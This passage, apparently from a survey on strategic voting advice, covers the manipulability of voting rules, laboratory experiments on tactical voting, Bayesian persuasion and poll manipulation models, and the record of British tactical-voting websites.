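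Nanson's rule, another of the five, shows how little protection a hardness proof can give against manipulation. The rule repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, and manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still learned to profit from manipulating it under two of the three models of voters' preferences.

Instant runoff's resistance to manipulation is also limited. With instant runoff, a network given only the honest-vote winner achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain, while with Minimax and Split Cycle the same information was nearly useless or led to losses.

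Borda is weak partly because an adviser can work out the effect of any false ballot from the candidates' point totals alone, which are just six numbers in a six-candidate race. Those totals follow directly from the head-to-head margins, which fits the finding that exact margins helped the networks more than bare majorities did mainly under Borda and under Black's rule, which falls back on Borda. Under instant runoff, a false ballot can change who is eliminated, and the adviser then needs to know how the first places would divide among the remaining candidates. With six candidates, there are 57 possible remaining groups of two or more.

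This differs from how much each voter has to reveal for an honest count. Borda requires more there, according to 2005 results by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that de Panafieu and colleagues summarise. In the worst case Borda needs voters' full rankings, whereas under instant runoff the counters can wait to ask for a voter's next choice until the current one is eliminated. An adviser doesn't have to question every voter, though, and can estimate six totals from a sample.

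The ranking of the rules also depends on how much the manipulator knows. Berker and colleagues compare a false ballot with extra honest ones, and by this measure Borda ranks far ahead of instant runoff in large electorates. But the measure assumes the voter has already found the best false ballot, so it doesn't account for how hard that ballot is to find under instant runoff.

The networks acted for a single voter while everyone else voted honestly, and the approach handles at most six candidates because a network needs a separate output for every possible ranking. The results therefore apply better to advice in a committee than to a campaign with thousands of followers.

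### What voters manage by themselves

Dellis and Kröger had 104 people in Quebec City and Montréal vote in elections like the four-voter one above. Each participant voted alongside three computerised voters whose ballots were shown on the screen. There were six sets of computerised ballots, half with three candidates and half with four, and each participant faced every set twice under each rule, for a total of 24 votes. Participants had to pass a test on the rule before voting. Because they could see the other ballots, they only had to calculate which ballot to cast, not guess how the others would vote.

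On the first attempt at each election, they voted as follows:

| Type of ballot | Instant runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best available | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Honest except for swapping the top two | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Closest to the computerised voters' ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

(The categories overlap, since the best ballot is sometimes the honest one or the swapped one.)

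Participants did worse under instant runoff than the first row suggests. More ballots are best under that rule, so a random choice would have been a best ballot about 19% of the time, against 12% under Borda. Participants did about twice as well as chance under instant runoff and four times as well under Borda. Some of their successes under instant runoff also look like luck, because they cast the same ballots almost as often (34.4% of the time) in elections where those ballots were not the best. Under Borda, they did so 20.4% of the time.

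A second try helped little. The share of best ballots rose to 38.8% under instant runoff, which could be due to chance, and to 53.5% under Borda. Of the people who had found a best ballot the first time, 92% cast it again under Borda but only 61% did under instant runoff, perhaps because the rest didn't know they had been right.

Campaigners for instant runoff often argue that its complexity makes people give up on tactics and vote honestly. Dellis and Kröger found only limited support for this. In one election where an honest ballot was the best choice under both Borda and instant runoff, 55% of participants voted honestly under Borda but only 22% did under instant runoff, where 36% swapped their top two candidates instead. The swap resembles abandoning a favourite who has no hope of winning under plurality. Participants may have carried that habit over to instant runoff, where it often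 doesn't help.

The stakes may explain some of the difference between the rules. In the two three-candidate elections where honesty was best under instant runoff, swapping the top two cost $2.50 on average. Under Borda, the same swap cost $10 compared with the best ballot, which gave participants a much stronger reason to think carefully. Complexity still seems to be the main cause. The only two participants who found a best ballot on every first attempt needed 170 seconds per vote under instant runoff and 81 under Borda.

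An earlier experiment seemed to find much more honest voting. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2009), Blais, Laslier and colleagues ran elections with 734 participants in France and Canada, in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at fixed points on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant had a position on the line and earned more the closer the winner was to it. Groups voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results after each vote, so they could learn which candidates had a chance.

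Under plurality, honest voting accounted for 69% of choices in the first election and 45% in the last. By then, 80% of choices fitted the simple tactic of voting for whichever of the two leading candidates is closer. Under approval voting, a strategic model predicted about 87% of decisions. People found two-round voting harder, and they deserted hopeless candidates but rarely voted strategically beyond that. Some voters would have done best to back the centrist in the first round, to keep out a candidate they liked less, yet 80% of them voted for the moderate closest to them.

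Four of the sessions used instant runoff. Blais and colleagues compared every pair of candidates on the ballots with the voter's true preferences and found only 300 of 2,986 pairs in the wrong order. They concluded that people vote honestly when strategy is too difficult to work out. But a ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so 300 reversals is about one per ballot. There would be just as many if every voter had swapped their top two candidates, and Dellis and Kröger point out that the result is consistent with such swaps. Blais and colleagues didn't calculate the best ballots under this rule, so it is unclear whether the reversals helped anyone.

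Kube and Puppe (2008) tested how information affects manipulation in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* They had 144 people at the University of Bonn vote under Borda in committees of three, with four options. One member of each committee knew the other two members' preferences and could get her favourite elected by burying her second choice, as long as the others voted honestly. In two versions of the experiment with different payments, 11% and 17% of the informed members tried this when they knew only the preferences. When they also saw the others' ballots before voting, 50% and 52% of those who could improve the result did so.

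Members who saw only preferences were reasonably cautious. Burying their second choice would have left their favourite just one point ahead of two other options, so one unexpected ballot could have ruined the plan. About a quarter of the uninformed members voted dishonestly, even though they had no information to exploit. At that rate, both of the other members would be honest only about 56% of the time. Nearly half of the informed members instead put their second choice first, which gave it a safe three-point lead and protected against an unexpected ballot. Dellis and Kröger observed the same swap, but in their experiment the other ballots were on the screen, so there was no such risk.

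### How well an adviser must know the other ballots

Half of Kube and Puppe's best-informed voters missed or passed up a profitable ballot, as did most of Dellis and Kröger's participants under instant runoff. A small program would have found one for all of them. Advisers with software would therefore remove whatever protection a complicated rule provides in these laboratory elections, where the other ballots were known exactly. In other elections, whether they would do so depends on how accurately the adviser can forecast the other ballots.

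In the 23-voter example, a single misread ballot is enough to make the advice harm the voters who follow it. Under instant runoff, the adviser told the nine BCA voters to put C first, so that C would win instead of A. Suppose one of the four voters the adviser listed as CAB really ranks the candidates CBA. Honest voting would then have elected B, the first choice of all nine, by 12 to 11. By following the advice, they elect C, their second choice, instead.

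The same misreading does no harm under Borda. Honest voting now produces a tie between B and C, and the adviser's recommendation to bury C elects B if one to five of the nine follow it. This is only one example, but it agrees with Holliday and colleagues' finding that Borda is easy to exploit with rough information and instant runoff is not.

In large elections the adviser usually has to rely on polls, and the elections that a small following could tip are the hardest to forecast. When only chance separates three candidates in a Borda election with a million voters, about 1,400 followers can close the typical gap of 1,400 points. A random poll of 1,000 voters would estimate that gap with a standard error of about 45,000 points, and the pollster would have to question half the electorate to reduce the error to 1,400. A poll of 10,000 would probably detect a real lead of 0.05 points per voter,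 but overturning that lead takes about 50,000 followers.

Polls may also collect the wrong information. Many collect only people's favourites, which tells the adviser roughly how many first places each candidate will get. In the six-candidate elections of Holliday and colleagues, networks with only that information could profit under plurality, perhaps barely under Borda, and under none of the other rules. An adviser who wants to recommend whole rankings needs a poll that collects whole rankings, or at least head-to-head choices.

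A bad forecast can also make the advice harmful. Berker and colleagues cite a finding that, under many rules, a voter cannot be sure a false ballot is safe without knowing a large share of the other votes. The adviser might recommend a false ballot only when the forecast is clear, and an honest one otherwise. This would reduce mistakes but also miss most chances to help the voter in close races.

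Some advice needs much less information. To help a group keep its last choice from winning, the adviser only has to be right about who is ahead. Under plurality, the networks did about as well knowing only the order of the candidates as knowing the numbers. Advice to desert a hopeless candidate for a stronger ally therefore needs little more than an ordinary poll. Voters can often work it out for themselves, as the participants in the experiment by Blais and colleagues did within four elections.

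Software makes the most difference where the rule is complicated and the other ballots are visible or nearly so. When a committee votes one by one in public, its last member can see every other ballot. A website or chatbot that asks its users to rank the candidates before it recommends anything may also have a better estimate of the other ballots than a pollster, because it collects many full rankings. However, its sample contains only people who wanted advice, and some of them will cast the ballots it recommends instead of the rankings they gave.

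## Steering voters by choosing what they learn

Advisers can also influence votes by choosing what voters learn. A campaign can decide how much to reveal about its candidate's position on an issue, and a pollster can decide which figures to publish. Publishing poll figures is closer to strategic advice than revealing facts about a candidate, which is persuasion.

Economists analyse the first case with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti apply it to elections in *Persuading Voters* (2019). A sender wants one candidate to win and will learn something that the voters don't know, called the state. Everyone starts with the same estimate of how likely each state is. Before learning the state, the sender publicly commits to a policy that fixes which messages to send in each state, or the probability of sending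 them. The sender then learns the state and sends messages according to the policy. Each voter uses Bayes' rule to update her estimate and votes for the candidate she expects to prefer.

### From messages to recommendations

The sender can get the same votes with recommendations as with any other messages. Suppose any of three leaflets would lead a voter to choose candidate D. If the sender replaces all three with the message "vote for D", the voter no longer knows which leaflet she would have received. But D was her best choice after each of them, so D is still her best choice on average. The sender can do the same for every other voter without changing anybody's vote. If the messages are public, the sender announces a list with a recommendation for each voter.

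The voters must still have good reason to follow the recommendations. With private messages, the condition for a voter *r* who hears "vote for *c*" and could vote for *c*′ instead is:

Σ<sub>θ</sub> μ(θ) · φ<sub>r</sub>(θ, *c*) · [u<sub>r</sub>(θ, *c*) − u<sub>r</sub>(θ, *c*′)] ≥ 0

Here μ(θ) is the initial probability of state θ, φ<sub>r</sub>(θ, *c*) is the probability that the sender recommends *c* to her in that state, and u<sub>r</sub> is how much she likes each candidate in that state. The sender can therefore recommend D in some states where she would prefer another candidate, as long as her gains in other states make up for it. With public messages, the condition must hold separately for every list of recommendations, because she also sees what the sender recommends to everyone else.

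### Three voters, then seven

In an example from Castiglioni and colleagues, three voters choose between D, whom the sender supports, and E. D holds one of three equally likely positions, and each voter likes a different one. A voter values D at +1 if D holds the position she likes and at −1 otherwise, and she values E at −1/4 regardless.

If the sender reveals nothing, each voter expects D to be worth (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so all three vote for E. If the sender reveals D's position, one voter prefers D but the other two elect E, so D has no chance of winning in either case.

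The sender can instead publicly rule out one of the two positions that D doesn't hold, chosen at random. If voters learn that D does not hold position 2, positions 1 and 3 are equally likely. D is then worth 0 on average to voters 1 and 3, who prefer that to −1/4, so D wins by two votes to one. This works whatever D's position is, so D's chance of winning is 100%. Private messages also give 100%, since the sender could tell each voter the same thing separately.

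Every announcement is true, and both voters who choose D have good reason to. But all three voters would do better on average if they ignored the sender, because a guaranteed victory for D is worth −1/3 to each of them and a victory for E is worth −1/4. Each announcement makes D more attractive to two voters at the expense of the third, who loses more than the other two gain. The model omits this loss because it includes how voters feel about their own votes but not how they feel about who wins.

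*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters in which privacy matters. Two voters like position 1, two like position 2, two like position 3, and the last prefers candidate D whatever D's position is. A voter who likes D's position values D 1/2 more than candidate E, and a voter who dislikes it values D 1 less than E. D needs four votes but gets only three if the voters learn D's true position.

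No public message can help. A voter with a favourite position chooses D only if she thinks D is at least two-thirds likely to hold it, and two different positions can't both be that likely. So D never gets more than three votes.

With private messages, the sender recommends D to the three voters who really prefer D and to one of the other four, chosen at random. A voter who likes position 1 always hears "vote for D" when D holds that position, and hears it a quarter of the time when D holds either of the other two. When she hears it, the probability that D holds position 1 is therefore 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is just enough for her to vote for D. D always wins by four votes to three, and one of the four would have voted against D if she had known D's position.

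The sender has to coordinate these messages. If the sender decided independently at random whether to tell each of the four voters "vote for D", none of them would hear it in 32% of elections, and D would win only the other 68%. The result depends only slightly on voters being exactly indifferent. If a disliked position lowered a voter's utility by 1.1 instead of 1, the sender could still win about 91% of the time.

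### What the sender can compute

Castiglioni and colleagues show that a computer can find the best private policy in time polynomial in the numbers of voters, candidates and states, both under plurality and under rules that require a fixed number of votes. For each voter and state, the sender only has to choose how often to recommend D, and can otherwise recommend the voter's true favourite. A simple formula then gives the highest possible chance that enough voters hear "vote for D" at once.

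For public messages, they prove that no fast method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best achievable chance of winning, unless P = NP. This holds even with two candidates. The sender has to find one set of beliefs under which enough voters prefer D, and it is hard even to tell whether such a set exists. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and the case with only three positions took a few lines of arithmetic to solve.

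The sender's task might be easier if voters followed recommendations that left them slightly worse off. In the seven-voter example, if voters accept a loss of up to 1/4, the sender can publicly rule out one position, as with the three voters, and D wins by five votes to two. The problem is still hard in general. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, prove under a standard assumption that finding even a rough solution takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They also give an algorithm that takes about that long. Polynomial time is enough if the sender also counts a result slightly short of a majority as a win.

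The same contrast appears when D must win a majority of districts. Castiglioni and Gatti show that the best private policy is still easy to compute. Choosing one message per district, such as a story in a local newspaper, is as hard as choosing a public message, because a country might have only one district. Computation becomes fast again if voters tolerate small losses and the sender accepts slightly lower thresholds for victory. Castiglioni and Gatti thought private messages might be impractical with so many voters, but chatbots have since made them much easier to send.

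### Polls that change the result

Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, in *Do We Care About Poll Manipulation in Political Elections?*, model plurality voters who believe a published poll and respond to it. Each voter considers the announced leader and any candidate whom her single vote could make the winner. She switches if the one she likes best is not the leader. The 23 voters from earlier show how much this can matter, with ties broken alphabetically:

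| Published poll (A, B, C) | Who switches | Final votes (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 8, 9, 6 | B |
| 8, 9, 6 (true) | Four CAB voters, to A | 12, 9, 2 | A |
| 8, 7, 8 (false) | Nine BCA voters, to C | 8, 0, 15 | C |

B loses if the true poll is published, because four of C's supporters see that C is beaten and that A needs only one more vote. The false poll reports two of B's votes as votes for C, so B's supporters conclude that the contest is between A and C. A pollster could therefore elect B by publishing nothing, A by publishing the true poll, or C by publishing the false one.

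Mousseau and colleagues prove that finding a successful false poll is NP-complete in general, but a simple method almost always works in large electorates. The pollster reports a close race between the favoured candidate and a slightly stronger opponent whom most voters like less. Everyone who prefers the favoured candidate to that opponent then votes for the favoured candidate. By their calculation, this succeeds at least 82% of the time with five candidates and 50 voters, and 99% of the time with 100 voters. Success is nearly certain if the pollster can shift a large enough fixed share of the votes in the poll, but if the number they can shift is small compared with the square root of the number of voters, the chance of changing the winner falls to zero as the electorate grows.

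Voters might notice a big lie. In one of Mousseau and colleagues' examples, the false poll gives no votes to a candidate whom three people have just named. Baumeister, Selker and Wilczynski, in *Manipulation of Opinion Polls to Influence Iterative Elections*, rule out such polls by requiring that the poll not contradict anything a voter can see. In their model, voters see their acquaintances' ballots as well as the poll, and can change their own ballots one after another. Finding a successful poll is still NP-hard in general, though not when there are few candidates.

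A voter who trusts such a poll can end up with her worst result. In their example with six voters and four candidates, each voter vetoes one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. A false poll exaggerates the vetoes against one voter's least favorite candidate. She decides it is safe to veto the leader instead, and her least favorite candidate wins.

Large distortions occur on social media. According to Tech Policy Press' *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections*, polls on X, formerly Twitter, favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 76% to 24% in 2024, although the race was close. It is much less clear how many voters believed these polls.

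### Polls in the laboratory

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, ran 288 elections in groups of 14 paid voters. In each election, four voters preferred Orange, then Green; four preferred Green, then Orange; and six wanted Blue, whom the other eight liked least. Blue would lose to either rival 8 to 6 head to head but would win a plurality vote if everyone voted for their favorite. Before half of the elections, the voters answered a poll under the same voting rule and saw the totals.

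| Rule | Blue wins without polls | Blue wins with polls | Blank or misleading poll answers from Blue's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% | 32% |
| Approval | 19% | 15% | 49% |
| Borda | 10% | 11% | 72% |

(A tie counts as a share of a win.)

The differences between elections with and without polls could be due to chance, since each figure comes from one session of 28 people. Firmer evidence comes from an earlier plurality experiment, *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), in which polls significantly reduced wins by candidates like Blue. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate was listed first on the poll and the ballot, so whoever chose the order of the names had some influence over the result.

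Under plurality, supporters of Orange and Green used the polls to agree on a candidate. In the 1996 experiment, one of the two candidates led the other in 44 polls, and the one ahead won or tied for first in 41 of the elections that followed. The two were tied with each other in the other four polls, and Blue won three of the elections that followed those and tied for first in the fourth.

Under approval and Borda, the same voters used the polls to judge how likely Blue was to win. They supported their second choice more when Blue was ahead and less when Blue was behind. So many voters reacted in the same way that the polls were often wrong, as happens when advice overshoots. Blue led nine Borda polls but won or tied only one of the elections that followed.

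Blue's supporters therefore wanted Blue to look weak, and under Borda they left most of their poll forms blank. This rarely worked, apparently because the other voters had learned to ignore the polls. Blue came last in 26 of the 48 Borda polls but won or tied for first in only four of the elections that followed.

### Promises, reasoning and shared messages

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender keeps to the announced policy. Suppose three voters face a proposal that has a 40% chance of being good. Each gains 1 if a good proposal passes and loses 1 if a bad one does. The sender publicly recommends every good proposal and two-thirds of the bad ones. A recommended proposal is then as likely to be good as bad, and if indifferent voters follow the recommendation, 80% of proposals pass. They follow it only because the sender reveals that the other 20% are bad. A sender who could break the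 promise would recommend everything, and the voters would have no reason to listen. Castiglioni and colleagues argue that a sender's need for a good reputation can make commitment realistic, which seems more plausible for an established pollster than for an anonymous account.

Private messages could get every proposal passed if voters followed them. The sender recommends a good proposal to all three voters and a bad one to only two, chosen at random, so to a voter who receives a recommendation, the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. But a careful voter would also consider when her vote matters. If the proposal is good, the other two will pass it without her. Her vote decides the result only if the proposal is bad, so she should vote against it. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) finds this problem more generally. When voters have the same preferences,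 the private policy that works best on sincere voters makes sincere voting a mistake for every one of them. The seven-voter policy avoids this problem because D always wins by one vote, which makes each of D's voters decisive.

Real voters may reason less carefully than the model assumes. *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?* (Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 375 people voted in groups of 15. Only some voters in each group knew the quality of the two candidates. The experimenters took five small polls before each election and published only the two that were best for one candidate, K. This raised K's average vote share by 16 percentage points compared with publishing all five polls, and by 8.6 points compared with publishing two at random. When the experimenters told voters how they had chosen the polls, K still gained 6.1 points compared with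 publishing all five. Participants' expectations closely followed the average of the published polls, which suggests that they corrected too little for the selection.

Voters can also compare messages. In the seven-voter example, the two voters who like position 1 are both told "vote for D" only if D holds that position. If each like-minded pair compares messages, the misled voter finds out and D loses every time. A sender who expected this could give both members of a pair the same recommendation, misleading each pair a quarter of the time in each state it dislikes, and D would still win half of the elections. In *Persuading Communicating Voters*, Kerman and Tenev (2022) study voters who see the messages of their direct contacts in a network, and find that this limited sharing often leaves the sender no worse off.

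## What happens when voters are advised

In the models discussed so far, voters follow a recommendation whenever they have good reason to. Real voters can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and even widely followed advice may not change the winner. Judging the effect of advice requires knowing whether voters received it, whether it changed their ballots, and whether those changes altered the result. Campaigners usually publish figures on how many people they reached, but experiments are better at showing whether people followed the advice.

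### Recommendations in the laboratory

Voting experiments have mostly tested persuasion, in which an expert tells voters which option is better. Members of laboratory committees rely on such an expert too much, and their decisions get worse, especially in large committees. Suppose each of 15 members has an independent 60% chance of being right about which of two options is better. If they all vote on their own judgment, the majority is right 79% of the time. If they all copy a better-informed expert who is right 70% of the time, the committee is right only 70% of the time too. With 101 members, accuracy falls much further, because a majority of independent judgments would be right 98% of the time.

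Experiments on school choice are closer to strategic advice, because the adviser recommends what to report without trying to change the person's preferences. *Lying through Their Teeth* (Guillén and Hing, 2013) tested advice about top trading cycles, a method of assigning pupils to schools. Each pupil points to her first choice, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. When the pointing forms a closed loop, every pupil in it gets the school she points to. The remaining pupils and schools then repeat the process.

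This method is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a single result that everybody shares, and here each pupil cares only about her own place. A pupil who is first in line at her local school can safely ask for a better one, because the local school keeps pointing to her until she has a place.

The participants were 109 students at the University of Sydney, each of whom played one pupil alongside three computerised ones. The best school was worth $20, the local school $15, and the other two $10 and $5. Everybody read a description of the method and worked through a practice problem. Some participants then read a short piece of advice, which Guillén and Hing described as the kind one might find in a newspaper or hear by word of mouth. The correct advice was to rank the schools truthfully, and the wrong advice was to be realistic and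 put a good local school first.

| Advice | Participants | Put the best school first | Put the local school first | Whole ranking truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 81% | 19% | 73% |
| Correct | 28 | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| Wrong | 29 | 34% | 66% | 28% |
| Both | 26 | 42% | 58% | 42% |

Two sentences of bad advice from an unknown source more than tripled the share of people who put the local school first. Even correct advice made people less truthful, although the groups were small and the difference, significant only at the 10% level, could be chance. Guillén and Hing conclude that most of the people who were truthful without advice were copying down the values on the screen and didn't understand why honesty was best. Solving the practice problem did not make a participant more likely to be truthful. All nine people who put the best school first and ended up with the worst one said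 afterwards that they would reconsider.

The false rankings seem to have cost people little. Guillén and Hing's figures imply that people who put the best school first got schools worth $14.46 on average, while everyone else got schools worth $14.62. A false ranking can't help under this method, so the 16-cent difference must be luck.

Correct advice can work better than it did in Sydney. In a laboratory auction where honest bidding was the best strategy, about 20% of bids were honest without advice, compared with 47% when the experimenters explained this to the bidders. But Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* that repeated explanations had failed with many highly educated applicants in a real matching system. Those applicants ranked a place without funding above a funded place in the same programme, even though the funding had no conditions.

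These results apply only partly to elections. The Sydney participants had no attachment to any school beyond the money, whereas a party's supporters may hate voting for another party. Each participant was also the only one in their market to receive advice, so there was no danger of overshooting. The experiment is most relevant to elections with a complicated rule and unfamiliar options, where voters have little basis for questioning the adviser's opinion.

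### Following a recommendation in a real election

Voting-advice applications rank parties by how closely their positions match a user's stated opinions on issues. The rankings don't account for which parties can win, so the advice isn't strategic, but the applications provide some of the best measurements of how real voters respond to a recommendation.

Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before and after the 2024 European Parliament elections. They invited a random half to use a voting advice application, and about 40% of those invited did so. The invitation had no detectable effect on turnout or on how many people switched parties. In both groups, about 18% voted for a different party from the one they had first preferred.

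The application affected which party people chose. Frese and colleagues compared parties that narrowly came first on a user's list with parties that narrowly missed first place. These parties agree with the user almost equally well, so a jump in votes for the party ranked first is probably due to the recommendation. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. An earlier randomised experiment in Switzerland, *Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention*, found that a similar application strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already preferred most.

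A few percentage points is far less than the effect of bad advice in the Sydney experiment. The difference makes sense because most voters know a good deal about the parties and have other sources of advice.

### How British tactical-voting sites choose a party

Each British constituency elects one member of parliament by plurality, so supporters of small parties often have a reason to vote for another party. *Encouraging loyalty and defection* (Núñez, 2024) reports that about a third of voters have had such a reason at recent general elections, and that between a third and a half of those voted tactically. That is roughly 11% to 17% of all voters.

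Websites that tell people which party to vote for have become a regular part of these elections. Hanretty, in *Tactical voting advice sites*, describes four that tried in 2019 to unite opponents of Brexit, which in practice meant opponents of the Conservatives. Tactical.vote usually recommended whichever opponent of the Conservatives had done best at the previous election. The People's Vote campaign talked to candidates and pollsters and studied other election results. Best for Britain's site, GetVoting.org, and Remain United used a statistical method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP).

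MRP is useful because even a large national poll contains few people from any one constituency. In June 2024 the pollster Survation questioned 22,149 adults for Best for Britain, an average of 35 per constituency. The method first uses the whole poll to estimate how different types of people vote, based on characteristics such as age, education and the kind of place they live in. It then weights these estimates by how many people of each type live in each constituency. Suppose 30% of young graduates and 10% of everyone else would vote Liberal Democrat. The party's estimate would be 18% in a constituency where 40% of voters are young graduates, and 12% where only 10% are.

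Real models have many more types and leave the analyst many choices. *Splitting the tactical vote?* (Nicholls and Hayton) compares three MRP models from the 2017 election, which predicted 304, 355 and 367 Conservative seats. The party won 317. MRP also has trouble with local peculiarities, such as a famous candidate.

Sites usually turn the estimates into advice by recommending the Conservatives' strongest opponent in each seat. Best for Britain (2024) lists 451 recommendations in its report on the 2024 election: 369 for Labour, 70 for the Liberal Democrats, seven for the Scottish National Party (SNP), three for the Greens and two for Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists. In another 179 seats, the group told people to vote as they liked because the Conservatives and other parties it opposed were too far behind to need stopping.

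Best for Britain sometimes overruled its own estimates. In Waveney Valley its model put Labour first, but the group recommended the Greens because they were campaigning hard there and Labour was not, and the Greens won. In South West Hertfordshire the group recommended the Liberal Democrats over Labour for the same reason, and the Conservatives won.

In 21 Scottish seats where the model put the SNP ahead, Best for Britain recommended Labour because it wanted more pro-European members on the government's side of the new parliament. A visitor to its site who only wanted to keep the Conservatives out might have been better off voting for the SNP. The visitor could not have told this from the recommendation alone, but the group also published its polling on the site, so a careful visitor could have noticed the conflict.

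### When the sites disagree

Advice to unite behind one candidate works only if people choose the same one. Nicholls and Hayton compare the task to economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle in which two strangers have to meet in New York without being able to agree on a place. Many people choose the clock at Grand Central Terminal because they expect others to think of it too. In British elections, voters often use the previous result in the same way. Almost half of the voters in marginal seats in 2019 could name the top two parties from the previous election, while only 6% of voters had used a tactical-voting site.

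If a site's model recommends the party that came second last time, it adds little to what many voters already know. If it recommends a different party, some tactical voters will follow the model and others the old result. An analysis that Nicholls and Hayton cite found that four sites gave differing advice in 125 of 632 seats in 2019.

The most painful case was Kensington, which Labour had narrowly won in 2017, with the Liberal Democrats a distant third on 12%. GetVoting.org nevertheless recommended the Liberal Democrat at first, then switched to Labour when the polls changed. The Conservatives beat Labour by 150 votes, and the Liberal Democrat got 21%. If 151 Liberal Democrat voters had chosen Labour, Labour would have kept the seat. Nobody knows how many Liberal Democrat voters were following the first recommendation, and some may have voted by post before it changed.

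Following advice to abandon a hopeless party is normally a safe vote, in Slinko and White's sense, because the group would otherwise get its last choice. It may not have been safe in Kensington, where Labour might have won without the advice. If so, anybody who left Labour because of the advice risked losing a result they would have preferred.

Finchley and Golders Green shows the opposite problem. Three of five sites recommended the Liberal Democrats, whose candidate was well known, and the other two couldn't decide. The previous result favoured Labour, which had got 44% against 7% for the Liberal Democrats. The Conservatives won with 43%, ahead of the Liberal Democrats on 32% and Labour on 24%. The three sites were right about who would come second, but too many people still voted Labour for the Liberal Democrats to win.

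Hanretty is less worried about disagreements. Most sites recommended the same party in most seats, and most of the seats where they differed were hard to call by any method. The sites also agreed more as the election approached, because Labour's support was growing and the Liberal Democrats' was shrinking. But tactical voting matters most in seats that are hard to call, so agreement elsewhere is only partly reassuring.

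In 2024 the sites disagreed about Bristol Central, where Thangam Debbonaire of Labour's shadow cabinet faced Carla Denyer, co-leader of the Greens. GetVoting.org recommended Labour. Byline Times' *Anti-Conservative Tactical Voting Website for General Election Crashes* (2024) reports subsequent complaints that the Conservatives had almost no chance there, so people could vote for whichever party they liked. The recommendation also seems to conflict with Best for Britain's policy of making no recommendation where the Conservatives were no threat.

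Daniel Green reported in *Labour supporters told to ignore tactical voting website backing Greens in Bristol* that Tactical.vote had recommended the Greens in a Bristol seat. The website argued that tactical voting hurts small parties overall and that there was no risk of the Conservatives winning this seat. A Labour organiser replied that this wasn't tactical voting.

He was right, but his objection also applies to GetVoting.org. When only two candidates can win, a voter can't do better than to vote for the one she prefers, so recommending either candidate to people who only wanted the Conservatives out was persuasion. The disagreement didn't harm the sites' shared aim, since Denyer won by more than 10,000 votes and the Conservatives finished far behind.

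### Whether the sites changed votes and seats

Hanretty estimated the effect of GetVoting.org's 2019 recommendations with a method much like that of Frese and colleagues. He compared seats where the site's model put the Liberal Democrats just ahead of the next pro-Remain party with seats where it put them just behind. A simple comparison of seats with and without the recommendation would have exaggerated the site's influence, because the Liberal Democrats were bound to do well in many of the seats where it recommended them. The recommendation raised the party's vote share by about 4.5 percentage points, roughly twice the usual advantage of a sitting MP.

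His first estimates were about 5 points for GetVoting.org (95% confidence interval 4 to 6) and 2.6 points for Remain United (interval 1.1 to 4.1) (Pack, *Did tactical voting sites benefit the Liberal Democrats?*).

An effect of 4.5 points is surprisingly large for sites that so few people used. It implies that about 4.5% of voters would have voted Liberal Democrat if the site recommended the party, but not if it recommended another. If only 6% of voters used any tactical-voting site, GetVoting.org's recommendation must have determined the votes of three quarters of those users, a higher rate of compliance than the Sydney students showed.

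There are more plausible explanations. More people may have used the sites in close seats, where their choice mattered most. Parties can print a favourable recommendation on their leaflets, newspapers can report it, and activists can move to seats where their party is recommended. Hanretty's figure would include all of these effects, so it is good evidence that the recommendations changed votes, but weaker evidence that individual visitors followed them. The figure is also for seats where the model had two parties almost level, and the effect may have been smaller elsewhere.

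The sites didn't stop the Conservatives from winning a large majority in 2019. Best for Britain credits its own campaign with saving six Labour seats. Even far better coordination might not have achieved much, according to *Tactical Voting and Electoral Pacts in the 2019 UK General Election*. If Labour had joined the pact in which the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Plaid Cymru stood aside for each other, the Liberal Democrats would have won only about eight more seats. By the end of the campaign, Labour had already won over many of the voters it could have gained from a pact.

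In 2024 the Conservatives lost heavily, and the tactical voting sites claimed a larger effect. Best for Britain found that 43% of voters had seen information about tactical voting and that 17%, about five million people, said they had voted tactically. It estimates that tactical voting of every kind decided 91 seats and that its site, GetVoting.org, was instrumental in 21 of them. The group has an obvious interest in reporting a large effect, and only the estimate of 21 seats concerns its own advice.

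Lockwood and Kirkland, in *Tactical voting*, doubt that tactical voting changed many seats. Labour's and the Liberal Democrats' national shares both rose slightly, which suggests to them that people moved from right to left rather than swapping votes between the two parties. This argument is weak, because if a thousand Liberal Democrats vote Labour in one seat and a thousand Labour supporters vote Liberal Democrat in another, the national shares stay the same but both seats could change hands.

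Tactical voting probably affected the 2024 UK general election. In *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, Miori and Green used a large survey to follow people's votes between 2019 and 2024 and found that Labour and the Liberal Democrats had each taken voters from the other. Tactical voting between the two parties increased where people thought the local race was close. The Liberal Democrats went from 11 seats to 72 while their vote rose only from 11.5% to 12.2%. This is good evidence that tactical voting mattered, but many of these voters could have decided how to vote from the last result or a leaflet.

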